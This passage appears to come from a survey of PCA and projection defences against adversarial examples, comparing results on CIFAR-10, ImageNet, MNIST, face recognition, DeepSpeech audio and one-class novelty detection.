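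On ImageNet the leading components matter more. For a ResNet-50, the first 1,241 components held 95% of the variance and 10% of the gradient, and the first 6,351 held 99% and 45%. If the scores did not change, a filter in front of this network would lengthen the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of $\|g\|_2/\|Pg\|_2$, which is about 3.1 with the smaller cutoff and 1.5 with the larger one. This is somewhat better for the defender than the low-frequency results of Guo and colleagues suggested, since they found about 40% of the gradient in 2,352 directions. Colour may explain part of the gap, because the network may be sensitive to smooth changes in hue, which PCA ranks low.

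The gradient's share in the leading components also changed during training. On CIFAR-10 it peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell, as the network found finer detail that helped it separate the classes. Li and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they deleted every component from the 800th onwards and encoded the label as a faint signal in one of ten trailing components, with the variance that component had before. Networks trained on it learned to use the faint signal and almost completely ignored the 800 components that held the picture.

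Their defence projects each training image onto $d$ components and then adds random noise along the next 10, with ten times the natural standard deviation. The noise is unrelated to the label, so a network that relies on those directions does badly in training. The noise also pushes the network to suppress the leftover random weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, which projection alone would leave in place.

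Li and colleagues measured robustness with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, the strongest they tried. The results for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 follow, with a comparison to TRADES, a method that trains on adversarial examples.

| Training data | Error on clean images | Average perturbation (L2) | Share of gradient in first 300 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5.92% | 0.090 | 4% |
| Projected, $d=800$ | 6.97% | 0.160 | 24% |
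| Projected, $d=800$, with noise | 8.82% | 0.208 | 46% |
| Projected, $d=300$ | 11.71% | 0.256 | 71% |
| Projected, $d=300$, with noise | 16.53% | 0.308 | 94% |
| TRADES | 21.22% | 0.664 | 42% |

Projecting the training images made the required perturbation 1.8 times as long while adding about one error per hundred images, and 2.8 times as long while adding about six. Bhagoji and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner had found almost no gain for convolutional networks on MNIST, so this is the best result for leading components on a convolutional network. In face recognition, the average perturbation for a ResNet-50 trained on 455,594 photographs of 10,575 people also grew, from 0.623 to 1.410 with $d=1{,}200$ and noise, while the error rose from 14.86% to 22.87%.

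These figures suggest that a filter at test time would add little to a network already trained on projected images, because most of the benefit is in its weights. For the network with $d=800$ and no noise, 82% of the gradient's squared length lay in the 800 retained components, so deleting the rest would lengthen the smallest perturbation by a factor of only about $1/\sqrt{0.82}$, or 1.1. With $d=300$ the factor is about 1.2.

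A perturbation of length 0.308 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 1.4 levels out of 255 per colour value, still too small to see. TRADES reached more than twice that length with a smaller share of its gradient in the leading components (42% against 94%), so moving the gradient into the retained subspace is not enough. The network must also become less sensitive within that subspace, which Li and colleagues concede their account does not address.

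They also combined the projection with another defence, Max-Mahalanobis center loss (MMC), which replaces the usual training loss. In these tests the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The two columns on the right give accuracy under projected gradient descent with 10 and 50 steps.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMC | 92.5% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
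| MMC, projected with $d=300$ | 87.9% | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| Ordinary loss, adversarial training | 84.0% | 50.5% | 48.9% |

Under a 10-step attack, the projected network looks nearly as robust as the adversarially trained one, and it is more accurate on clean images. With 50 steps, it loses a third of the accuracy it had left after 10, while the adversarially trained network loses less than two points. Because the extra steps helped the attack so much, it has not yet found the worst perturbations, and a longer attack would probably push accuracy below 29.2%. The projected network is still three times as accurate as the plain MMC network at 50 steps, so the projection does help, but it comes close to adversarial training only under the 10-step attack.

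### A PCA layer with adversarial training

The two experiments on combining projection with adversarial training, both using handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format), gave conflicting results. A defender might expect the two methods to work well together if projection reduces sensitivity outside the retained subspace and adversarial training reduces it inside.

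In *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*, Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022) put a fixed PCA layer in front of fully connected networks with up to four hidden layers, and compared it with a trainable layer of the same size and with a random projection. Their attack passed gradients through the PCA layer, took 100 steps and restarted ten times from random points, so it fairly tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it. With ordinary training, the PCA networks kept more accuracy under attack in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. There was a best number of components, as Carlini and Wagner had also found, and a careless choice gave poor results.

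The gain was narrower with adversarial training. Al-Najjar and Megyeri trained against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The PCA networks did better than the baseline against L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training, but about the same against the L-infinity attack, which was. In this experiment, a defender who trained against the kind of attack they would face would therefore gain nothing from the PCA layer.

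*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* reports the opposite. Its networks have a built-in PCA layer and extra width to make up for the smaller input. With adversarial training, both clean accuracy and accuracy under a 40-step attack fell significantly as the number of components shrank, and they fell by more than with ordinary training. The paper's explanation is that PCA minimises the distance from the data points to a plane, while adversarial training increases their distance from the planes at which the network's units switch on and off. But these are different planes. PCA fits a subspace close to the data, and a unit's switching plane can still lie far from the data within that subspace.

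The size of the attack is a more likely reason. The networks trained against changes of 0.3 per pixel, three times the limit that Al-Najjar and Megyeri used. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network that takes them as direct input can undo a change of 0.3 by rounding them. A PCA layer adds up the pixels before the network can round them, and for a component with equal weights on all 784 pixels, changes of 0.3 can add up to a shift of 8.4. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

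The baseline's low accuracy also weakens the negative result. Without PCA, the adversarially trained fully connected network had only 66.4% clean accuracy on MNIST and 49.8% under attack, compared with 97.5% and 78.9% for a convolutional network of the same family. A network that already struggles to learn the task is likely to get worse when it receives less information. The drop after adding PCA shows that a PCA layer can hurt adversarial training, but it is weak evidence that the two conflict in general.

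### How much of the input a task can spare

How much a projection harms performance depends on the system's task, and the harm seems to be large for speech recognition. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Networks in Audio Domain*, Alparslan, Alparslan and Burlick made 25 adversarial recordings, all of which DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech-to-text network, transcribed wrongly. DeepSpeech still transcribed none of them correctly after they applied PCA to the recordings. They concluded that PCA is not a good defence for audio.

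Another experiment by Alparslan and colleagues undermines that conclusion. They applied PCA to ordinary recordings, with no adversarial perturbation, and DeepSpeech failed on all of those too, whatever percentage of the components they kept. They present this as a new black-box attack. Unless they used much gentler settings on the 25 adversarial recordings, DeepSpeech would have failed on those whether or not PCA removed the perturbations, so the test can't show whether it did. The results do show that this form of PCA makes speech unusable for a network that has not trained on its output.

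A novelty detector trains on a single class, such as images of the digit 8, and has to determine whether a new image belongs to it. The usual design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the image to a short internal code and reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is the novelty score, because the network should reconstruct an 8 well and a 3 badly. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* argues that such a network can tolerate a much heavier projection than a classifier can. The detector only has to keep the information about one class, not everything a classifier needs to distinguish all of its classes.

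The method applies PCA to the internal code twice, first to reduce its channels to one and then to keep a few components of the remaining spatial map. Finally, it expands the result to the code's original size for the decoder. The components update with the network's weights during training and stay fixed afterwards, so an adversarial input can't change them as it can change per-image components.

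Geometry supports the argument for one direction of attack. Suppose that after the projection the decoder can produce only images that look like an 8, and that some picture of a 3 is at least a distance $D$ from all of them. An attacker who wants the detector to accept the 3 adds a perturbation $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, the reconstruction error is still at least

$$D-\|\delta\|_2 .$$

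If $D$ is 6 and the detector accepts errors below 4, the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 2, however that perturbation changes the internal code. A classifier has no such safeguard, because it never compares its answer with the input. The bound is weak if the decoder can still produce something like a 3, because $D$ is then small. It also doesn't cover the opposite attack, which makes a genuine 8 look novel by spoiling its reconstruction. Against that attack, the heavy projection can help only by leaving the attacker few ways to change the code.

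The evaluation included an informed attacker. The projection is differentiable, so gradient attacks pass through it. The attacker raised the error of known-class images and lowered the error of novel ones. The method improved robustness across eight attacks, five datasets and seven detectors. It also uses adversarial training, so the full system's robustness can't all be attributed to the projection.
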